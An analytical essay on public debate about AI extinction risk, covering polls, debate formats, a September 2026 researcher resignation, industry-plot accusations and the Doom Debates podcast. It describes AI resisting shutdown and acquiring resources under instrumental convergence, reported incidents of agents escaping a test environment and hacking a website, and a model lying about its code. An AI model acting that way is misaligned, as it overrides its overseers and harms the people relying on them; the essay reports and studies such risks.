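# Public Debates on AI Extinction Risk and Whether They Reach the Indifferent

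## The risk, the formats and the indifferent audience

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have argued about it in public since 2023, in staged debates, on podcasts and in open letters, mostly before people who already cared. Whether these arguments can reach anyone else depends on what the rest of the public thinks. A large share of people tell pollsters that AI may well destroy humanity, but very few behave as though they believe it.

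In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" (YouGov, 2025). Four months later, the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in what PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. About 300 people came, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The comparison is loose because the poll was American and the march British, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

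### The argument, the doubts and P(doom)

The argument for taking the risk seriously starts, roughly, with the fact that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Developers train such a system by rewarding outputs that score well rather than writing its goals line by line, so its goals may differ from what they wanted in ways their tests miss. Almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying switched on, acquiring money and computing power, and keeping people from changing the goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. If a system far more capable than the people trying to stop it took those steps, it would probably succeed, and nobody would get a second try. In a slower version of the argument, without a sudden seizure of power, firms and governments hand over one decision after another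 because AI makes them faster and more cheaply, until people can no longer take those decisions back.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes two objections that kept coming up in conversations with friends and family. The first is that people have wrongly predicted disaster from new technology many times, from the printing press to the internet. Wilson answers that no law of nature guarantees survival, and that nuclear fears did not come true partly because people acted on them. That is fair, though a long record of false alarms is still a reason to start out skeptical of the next one. The second objection is that a machine has no desires and therefore no reason to turn on anyone. This seems weaker, because the argument for risk requires only a system that pursues an objective literally and competently. Better-informed doubters question particular steps in that argument, such as whether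 training really leaves a dangerous gap between intended and actual goals, whether developers would catch the problem in weaker systems first, and whether intelligence alone is enough to overpower institutions that control the physical world. Others object to the topic itself. SmarterArticles reports that Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues.

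People who follow the subject often summarize their view as P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans was "more than ten per cent within the next decade". These estimates are comparable only if they cover the same outcome, period and conditions. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years, but someone else might include permanent loss of control at any date, or assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

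P(doom) also corresponds poorly to survey answers. Someone who puts the chance at 12% and spends a career on the problem could honestly tick "not very likely" in the YouGov poll, and would then look less concerned than a respondent who ticks "somewhat likely" and may never think about it again.

### Belief, worry and salience

How many people believe in the danger depends heavily on how a pollster asks. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a June poll for the magazine The Argument. Public First polled for POLITICO in mid-September 2026. Fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging at the time, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of that month.

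| Poll | Date | Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, reported by SmarterArticles | September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
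| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The figures range from 27% to 73%, so quoting only one could mislead. They differ partly because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so questions about concern will draw more agreement than questions about likelihood. Many respondents probably also have no settled view. YouGov's published answers to the October 2025 question include no "not sure" responses, although 13% chose that option when the same survey asked how AI would affect humanity. In that survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it, so at least 24% must have said both. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other,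 but the overlap suggests that people judged each statement separately.

Because the questions differed, the rise from 53% to 63% is also poor evidence that the September warnings changed minds, though SmarterArticles interprets it that way. YouGov's comparison over time is more useful. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The more recent figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* are 61% and 44%, so worry has grown among liberals but not among conservatives.

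Salience measures how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, not whether they are worried when asked. Jain's poll provides the best evidence on the gap because it measured both in the same people. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, about 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. Most of the 6% therefore had some other worry about AI in mind.

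The pattern extends beyond the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. It also puts the share of people concerned about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls. The pattern was already present in 2023, when the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, although 22% thought AI-caused extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years.

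September 2026 apparently did not change the ranking much. In an AP-NORC survey before the November midterm elections, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's polling. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of some 80,000 people. Such questions understate concern about secondary issues, since a problem can matter to many people and come first for almost none. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a fear shared by half the country or more had become a priority.

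People can want AI developed more cautiously without ranking it as a major issue. A Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% favored making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, and Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% agreed with the statement in the title. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue, from earlier research on policymaking, that when the public does not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome, whatever people would say if asked.

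### Three kinds of indifference

The indifferent audience is made up of people unmoved by the risk. Some have not heard of it, some have heard of it but do not believe it, and some believe it but do nothing. An organizer who plans one event for all three groups will probably misjudge most of the people in them.

People who are unaware of the risk need to be told about it, perhaps only briefly. Public knowledge of AI is patchy. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that just under half of US adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer could assess its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. Wilson had 100 Americans read one of four short explanations of the risk and answer questions, which took three minutes on average, and 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe afterwards. That figure is somewhat doubtful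 because there was no comparison group, 20 of the readers were friends and family, and the only measure was to ask people straight afterwards whether the text had changed their view, so some may have said yes out of politeness. Still, a brief explanation plausibly has some effect on people who have never had one. A two-hour debate between experts, who assume the listener already knows what they are arguing about, is a poor substitute. It is hard to say how many people remain unaware after September 2026, because a poll question about extinction itself makes respondents aware of the risk.

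The unconvinced doubt that the claim is true, so they need reasons from somebody they are prepared to believe. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. That fits the split in YouGov's figures and Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In theory, debate suits the unconvinced better than it suits the other two groups, but who the speakers are may matter as much as what they argue. Engagious also found that respondents supported six policy measures on AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so some of the unconvinced will support such measures without being persuaded of the risk.

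The quarter of voters in Jain's poll who are convinced but unmoved already accept the danger, so another argument for it would probably add little. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make the issue matter more to them. YouGov's October 2025 results fit this view: 47% expected AI to be mostly negative for humanity, and 32% expected that for themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues blame a tendency to avoid thoughts of death, a weak intuition for exponential growth and the lack of any personal experience to connect to the risk. They have a position to defend, since in their paper they argue for talking about nearer harms, and extinction ranked last in their own message test.

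A simpler explanation is that people do nothing because they see nothing useful to do. They lack efficacy, the belief that an effective response exists and that they can carry it out. Some of the group may not be convinced of the risk at all, since agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. The polls don't separate these groups, which matters because the unconvinced still need persuading, while the others need to hear about something they can do.

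### The formats

Six formats come up repeatedly in discussions of how to argue about AI risk in public.

- In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a fixed motion and the audience votes before and after. The side that gains more votes usually wins.
- A podcast debate is a long recorded argument between opponents, with or without a host. It seldom has a vote, and listeners pick it out for themselves.
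- In a moderated conversation, a chair questions people who disagree and holds them to one point until it is clear where they part. Nobody wins.
- In an exchange of letters, the writers answer each other in turn over days or weeks, with time to check a claim before replying to it.
- In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement and the evidence that would settle it.
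- For a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of the public, have its members read balanced material and discuss it with one another and with experts, and then survey them again.

A format is cooperative if the participants share a task, which is usually to find their cruxes. A crux is a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. A format is truth-seeking if participants do better by ending up right than by winning. The two qualities often go together, but two friends can talk cooperatively without testing any claims, and a hostile cross-examination sometimes exposes a false claim faster than a friendly conversation would.

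Neither quality has much to do with reach. An adversarial collaboration may be the best available way to learn what two experts really disagree about, but its report may get only a few hundred readers, nearly all of them already interested. A podcast debate can draw a huge audience but teach it mainly which guest thinks faster. A deliberative poll uses random selection, which brings in people who would never have chosen to attend a debate, including all three kinds of the indifferent. But it reaches only as many as fit in the sample, and everyone else has to hear about it some other way.

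## Why the discussion stayed in small communities

Until about 2023, most serious argument about AI existential risk happened on a few blogs and forums, among people who already knew the terms. Some people attribute this to the speakers, who were hard to follow and mostly addressed each other, and others to the listeners, who may have psychological reasons to tune the subject out. The subject suddenly reached a mass audience in September 2026, which allows a rough test of both explanations.

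### Debates among insiders

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether AI might leap ahead of humanity almost overnight. In Haggstrom's (2013) summary, an AI that is better than people at designing AIs builds a still better one, which does the same, until within weeks or even hours one system can take over the world. The debaters called this "foom", and Yudkowsky thought it likely. Hanson agreed that machines would probably outdo people at nearly every mental task eventually. The wiki entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes him objecting to a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources overtakes everyone else in a few weeks.

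Anyone could read the posts for free, but probably few outsiders finished them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which collects them with guest posts, a technical report and the transcript of a 2011 rematch, runs to 730 pages. The rematch took place at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Besides being long, the debate assumed that superintelligence was plausible, which at least one reader doubted. A blogger at the economics site Econlib agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible, and saw "two obvious reasons to yawn". The debaters did not reach agreement either. When Hanson later discussed the same questions with Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and whose view is close to Yudkowsky's, Hanson's P(doom) was below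 1% and Shapira's was around 50%.

By 2022 there were working systems to argue about. That June the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed whether larger versions of language models such as GPT-3 would overcome their mistakes. Alexander argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) described e-mails on the same questions. The psychologist Steven Pinker, Ernest Davis, Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities. Aaronson then hosted an essay by Pinker and replied to it. These writers had far more readers than the 2008 debaters, but they mainly discussed what language models could do, and extinction was only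 a minor topic.

At the end of 2022 the alignment company Conjecture tried to bring experts' disagreements into the open. It modeled the project on a 2021 series from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. The last installment of that series needed a color key to distinguish the two main speakers' chat from other chat, e-mails and follow-ups. Conjecture held two-hour written discussions on private Slack channels, usually about how hard alignment would be. Where possible, a moderator helped participants find the cruxes of their disagreement. In one published discussion, Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center compared reasons for pessimism, including a race between companies.

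The planned outlets were Alexander's blog, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so even if the plan had fully succeeded, the discussions would have reached much the same readers as before. This was consistent with Conjecture's goal of helping people in the field understand each other's positions well enough to coordinate. For most of this period, the people involved were not trying to reach the public.

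### Explanations that blame the speakers

Technical vocabulary kept some people out. After Pinker's 2022 essay, an admirer complained that Pinker had debated AI risk for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence or corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). Another reader answered that good introductions were easy to miss. Pinker may have known these ideas and thought little of them, but a casual reader would have been even less likely to learn them.

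By 2023, though, people were making the case in plain English. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google that May to speak freely and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk the most successful attempt so far to get public attention, but they found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Jargon therefore explains the small readership of the 2008 debate better than it explains the low interest after 2023.

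The argument also has many steps, and a listener can reject any of them. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the conclusion about a 26% chance. That is still alarming, but a person who rejects one step outright, as the Econlib blogger did, has no reason to hear the rest. But people accept long arguments about vaccines or bridge design that they couldn't reproduce, because they trust someone who has checked them. The number of steps probably matters most when no such person is available.

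For years, few people were available to debate. Yudkowsky took part in the debates of 2008, 2011 and 2021, and Alexander and Aaronson had readers who overlapped with his. Many people who could have broadened the discussion were not free to speak. Conjecture invited staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and promised that they could edit the transcript or veto publication. Most people it contacted were very interested, but many later said their organizations would not let them share their views publicly. One OpenAI researcher took part, but OpenAI then strongly recommended against publishing the discussion. This evidence is directly about AI, but it comes from one project, and Conjecture thought its own lack of status in the field was partly to blame.

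The remaining explanation is that people spoke on forums where the audience already agreed, but moving to an open platform did not help much by itself. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post on X accusing the company of putting products ahead of safety drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million. Both were probably seen far more widely than anything on LessWrong, yet neither started a national argument.

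### Explanations that blame the listeners

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that spreading the same message more widely would not have been enough, because most people resist the message. The three barriers they describe are avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and lacking a personal reference point. They take all three from research on other subjects, such as cancer care, advertising and memory. Their evidence on AI itself consists of polls, search trends and a message test, which suggest that extinction interests people less than other AI topics but don't show why.

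The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world, so they minimize or reject whatever reminded them. This is the weakest of the three explanations, because the theory's central findings have replicated badly. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants repeated a classic 1994 experiment and could not reproduce its result, with or without the original authors' involvement. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) discusses Chen and colleagues' review of more than 800 studies and suggests that the review may discredit the theory for good.

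One part has held up better. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and confirmed that experimenters can bring death-related thoughts to mind, with the strongest effect when measured immediately. But this does not show that such thoughts lead people to reject a warning about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues also raise a counterexample that weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion and policy. They attribute this to audiences being able to relate it to Hiroshima and to the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may well be right, but it supports only the claim about reference points. If thoughts of death were enough to make people shut out a message, a film about mass death should have failed too.

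The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is firmer. Experiments showed this bias in 1975, and later work found it even in educated people who knew about it. It could easily make people too relaxed about how soon AI will become dangerous. It seems less likely to stop them worrying about the danger itself, since Trippenbach and colleagues themselves report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. The bias also doesn't explain the position of Hanson, an economist who based part of his case on the history of economic growth.

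A missing reference point is the most plausible of the three barriers, though the original finding is narrower than the claim Trippenbach and colleagues base on it. It shows that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but not that they are more likely to act on it. Their evidence from AI is that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on a young person's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Parents could imagine that happening in their own homes. But a shocking and heavily covered death would have drawn searches anyway, so the timing cannot show that personal relevance caused the increase.

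### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in a seven-post thread on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The first post passed 100 million views within days, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, put it at 173 million by September 25, about 28 times the figure for Leike's. Views do not show that anybody read or believed the post. The post about AI killing everyone had only 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on September 10.

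Unlike earlier resignations, this one drew public agreement from people still working at the companies. Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% in support of Coxon, and said Anthropic had no plan that was "clearly on track". Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the post's reach to these replies rather than to its message. The replies surely helped, but senior colleagues also had more reason to respond to a post that was already spreading.

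On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Amodei expected AI's capabilities to become "quite scary" within six months to a year. Altman and Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace development, and Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. None of the three called for the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon had suggested might be necessary, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

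People well outside the subject's niche were now discussing it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. The public radio station WNYC devoted an episode to the subject, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI's salience rose more in one week than in the previous year. It rose from a low base, since voters still ranked AI well behind the economy as a priority that autumn.

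An event and the testimony of insiders brought the warning to the mainstream after years of argument had not, but it is hard to say which mattered more. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) relays the theory that people were more receptive because OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. The incident gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong when many already worried about jobs and data centers. The warning also received some professional publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes.

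The previous July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. There was no comparable reaction, despite the alarming incident and the many insiders who signed. But the letter asked for policy tools, and nobody had given up a job to make the request. Leike had given up his in 2024, but he had no such incident to point to and got little public support from colleagues. The later reaction probably required the combination of an incident, a blunt statement, a personal sacrifice and confirmation from people in a position to know.

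This favors the explanation about messengers over the other explanations about the speakers. Coxon's thread contained little argument, so readers only had to decide whether to trust the people who were alarmed.

The surge is some evidence against the psychological barriers, since a message about death and self-improving machines spread faster than any milder one had. It does not refute them, because Trippenbach and colleagues had predicted that blunt warnings would catch attention and then be dismissed, and they were mainly concerned with whether people would mobilize. Before September, the pollsters at The Argument had come closer to predicting the surge when they suggested that opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real. They compared it to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

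### The charge of an industry plot

Within days critics were calling the warnings a plot, though they disagreed about its purpose. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that talk of extinction advertises the technology's power. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story imposed by the industry. On the right, the researcher Parker Thayer saw a well-funded operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". His main evidence, as Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, is that two major funders of AI safety groups, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also investors in Anthropic. Musk, who had endorsed pacing, called the affair a "psy op".

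These stories partly conflict, since a company hoping to sell more AI would hardly want it regulated out of existence. The most coherent version is regulatory capture, in which rules become so expensive to follow that only today's leading companies can compete.

On September 14, President Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He also compared the fears to warnings about climate change, as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports.

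*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is the fullest reply. If the companies had invented the danger, experts with no stake in them should be less worried, but Alexander finds no sign of that. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Former employees such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo risked large amounts of company stock to speak out. Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

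This is strong evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them. It does not show that the warnings are correct, and a company can still profit from a warning it believes. Marcus (2026) takes roughly this middle position in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He rejects the extinction scenario, but he also rejects the attacks on Coxon's character and values the thread as testimony about what people at the two companies think.

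Johnston directed the accusation back at the people making it. Johnston used more than 10,000 posts on X to identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, each of which spiked right after the resignation. Much of the activity came from accounts with links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups. Other accounts had no known ties to the industry. Because Johnston searched for accounts pushing this story, the data cannot show what share of all skeptics they represent. Johnston also accepts that the safety groups are well funded too.

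The dispute shows a drawback of relying on insiders to reach the indifferent. Their jobs at the companies made the warning credible but also let critics say they had an ulterior motive. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so many listeners were probably ready to believe the critics.

### Whether attention brought partisan division

The first reactions came from both parties, although Ough notes that most of the dozens of members of Congress who called for action were Democrats. By late September the public was divided by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

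The gap was not entirely new. Before the resignation, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, although an undated study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. The questions differ too much to measure how much the gap widened in September, but YouGov's comparison with 2023 shows that it grew because liberals became more worried while conservatives ended up about where they began. Conservatives' worry may have risen in between and fallen after Trump's remarks, but two polls three years apart cannot show that.

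Some of the disagreement is about what to do, not about whether the danger exists. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents in POLITICO's September poll were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked what US companies should do about the pace of development, and 77% chose slowing down or stopping until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. Conservatives may therefore agree with a warning that doesn't mention China, but stop agreeing as soon as an opponent brings China up.

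## The case for debating in public

People who favor public debate start roughly from the idea that an opponent who wants to bring up China will do so whether or not anyone is there to reply. Objections to the risk already circulate on podcasts and social media, so supporters think someone who can answer them should do so in front of the same audience. Shapira has argued this at length and started Doom Debates in mid-2024 to put it into practice.

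### What debate is supposed to achieve

In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a talk to online video makers, Shapira (2026) described being frustrated by podcasts on which prominent people, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, dismissed the danger from AI while the host nodded along. "People will just spout their own perspectives, and they don't get challenged," Shapira said. A debate puts them opposite someone who knows the subject and can ask follow-up questions.

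The computer scientist Moshe Vardi is a good example. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but came on the show to argue that AI will take people's jobs without killing them. *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* (Shapira, 2026) ends with Vardi's reasons for signing, which a friendlier host might never have asked about.

So far, only people willing to debate have had to explain themselves. About one invitation in ten succeeds, and Shapira has had no reply from Altman or Amodei. They lose nothing by refusing while the audience is too small for their absence to matter. Shapira accepts this and says the show will have succeeded when prominent people can no longer conveniently ignore an invitation.

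Debate is also supposed to make the subject respectable. The donation page *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (Shapira) describes the goal as "society-wide common knowledge" that experts and leaders take the risk seriously. A belief is common knowledge when many people hold it and each knows that the others do. Someone who fears AI but expects to be laughed at will probably keep quiet, and may speak up after watching a Nobel laureate discuss the fear for an hour.

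A public debate could reach people who believe in the danger and do nothing, even if neither side wins. It needs a very large audience, because each viewer has to think that many other people saw the same thing. That is easier to believe of a presidential debate than of a specialist podcast.

Conjecture holds that public debates "spread truth by testing ideas and filtering out weaker arguments", and that arguing in public forces people either to stay consistent over time or to revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. Sometimes a debate at least identifies what the two sides disagree about. In 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving car company. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz, blogging as geohot (2023), was delighted that they had reached "an empirical point of disagreement", which was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate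 in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Yudkowsky thought they could and Hotz thought they couldn't. The answer bears on whether several powerful AIs would join forces against people or fight among themselves.

Finally, people who would never sit through a lecture may watch an argument. One of the video makers told Shapira that she had held her audience less well when she stayed neutral and showed both sides. Shapira also adds a lot of showmanship. Robots sing a theme song before guests give their P(doom), and Shapira has dressed as a policeman, the "Logic Cop", to point out flaws in somebody's reasoning. Even so, more than half of viewers leave within the first minute, so Shapira and a producer spend a couple of hours on that minute alone.

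### How Doom Debates works

The show releases one or two episodes a week, often an hour or longer. Shapira looks for well-informed guests whose P(doom) is lower than his own 50%, asks them why, and tries to change their minds. He accepts that anything from 10% to 90% is defensible.

In the simplest kind of episode, Shapira lays out the argument one step at a time and asks where the guest gets off the "doom train". This format takes little preparation and suits an argument with many steps rather well, since the guest has to name the one that fails. But for a guest with a large body of public work, such as the economist Noah Smith, Shapira may listen to eight hours or more of it in the week before, write an outline, and read the guest's own sentences back during the recording. Many episodes are closer to interviews. Shapira thinks debates and interviews overlap, because nobody can attack a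 position properly without first finding out what it is.

Guests have included Yudkowsky, Marcus, the physicist Max Tegmark, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI policy. Shapira also answers people who have not come on the show, such as the physicist Roger Penrose and the investor Ben Horowitz. This lets him respond to people even if they refuse to appear, but those episodes have the fault he finds in other podcasts, since the person under attack isn't there to respond.

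The host isn't neutral either. The show's declared mission is to lower P(doom), and Shapira wants everyone to have a thoughtful position on extinction, "ideally one that doesn't dismiss it as meaningless or <1% chance". Hanson's view would not meet that standard. Shapira therefore argues one side while also running the conversation and overseeing the edit. Shapira is at least open about this, and sometimes concedes points. According to the show notes in *Doom Debates!* (Shapira), the researcher Quintin Pope, who argued in 2023 that alignment was basically solved, forced Shapira to update.

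The audience is small and very male. In February 2026 Shapira reported 150,000 YouTube subscribers, 96% of viewers male, and about 2,000 hours of viewing per video. That is less than a minute per subscriber, so either most subscribers rarely watch or the subscriber count in the transcript is wrong. Viewing hours are the better guide, and by the second half of the year they had passed 20,000 a month, along with more than 10,000 podcast downloads. That averages about 27 people watching at any given moment. Shapira estimates that Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast is about 25 times ahead, and hopes to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold within three years.

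Donations pay for nearly everything. Seventy viewers have given more than $200,000 in total, and one of them gave $150,000. Advertising brings in roughly $5,000 a year, while production costs $150,000, most of which is the producer's salary. Shapira takes no pay. Donations let a small show afford a proper studio, but they weaken the pressure to attract new viewers, because these donors are paying for a cause they already believe in, while an advertiser would pay for more viewers of almost any kind.

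### Flags and a $10,000 fee

On June 6, 2026, Shapira took the show to LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley for the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. The format came from *Surrounded*, a series by the video company Jubilee in which one person faces a circle of opponents. Shapira defended three claims for up to 15 minutes each: that godlike superintelligence is coming soon, that developers won't align the first such systems with human interests, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did. Challengers came up one at a time, and the producer called the next one when half the audience had raised flags. In the transcript Shapira (2026) published, nine people took ten turns, averaging less than four minutes each.

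There was little real disagreement about the first claim. One challenger thought that training such a system might take more electricity than exists. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts, and the challenger settled on "not before 2032". Shapira considered that soon and was prepared to call even 2050 "pretty soon", which made the claim easy to defend.

Another challenger, Federico, asked how the show's own success should change the odds, since disaster becomes less likely if warnings like Shapira's redirect researchers toward safety. Shapira answered that humanity is "generally insane" and not on course to react sensibly. That answer is in tension with the case for debating in public, which assumes that enough people respond to argument. The two views are compatible if debate helps only a little, or if it can't work until far more people are listening, but Shapira didn't address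 this before the flags went up.

The second claim produced a better exchange. Ishan argued that a model starts training blank, with no inclination to kill anybody, so developers aren't concealing a hostile nature. On this view, when a model lies about its code, its developers have accidentally rewarded lying. Shapira compared superintelligent self-copying programs to life on the early Earth, a state that matter tends to fall into once it becomes possible. Ishan asked for evidence that AI tends toward killing people, but the producer called time as Shapira began to answer. Slava then argued that future systems will be teams of agents whose messages to each other people can read. Shapira agreed that this design would be easy to inspect, but worried about a program that escapes its developers, as computer viruses have done, and has reasons to make itself unreadable.

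Shapira came off worst on the third claim, where the argument was that many rival powers, each with an obedient superintelligence, would end up in something like an unstable nuclear arms race. William pointed out that the first aligned system might have a month's lead and could use it to keep the peace. Marius added that someone trying to prove doom in three steps can't simply assume, at the third step, that there will be many rivals. When asked whether a single winner was more likely, Shapira replied, "That's a good question. I haven't thought about it."

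That strongly supports the claim that debate exposes weak arguments, since the weak argument came from an experienced host who had presumably made it many times. In a lecture it would have gone unnoticed. The flags were less successful. They kept things moving, but they cut off the exchange with Ishan just as it reached the evidence, and they measured impatience more than persuasion. Shapira told challengers not to take them personally, because some probably expressed dislike of the host's own answers. The transcript records no vote on the claims themselves, so we can't tell from it whether anyone in the room changed their mind.

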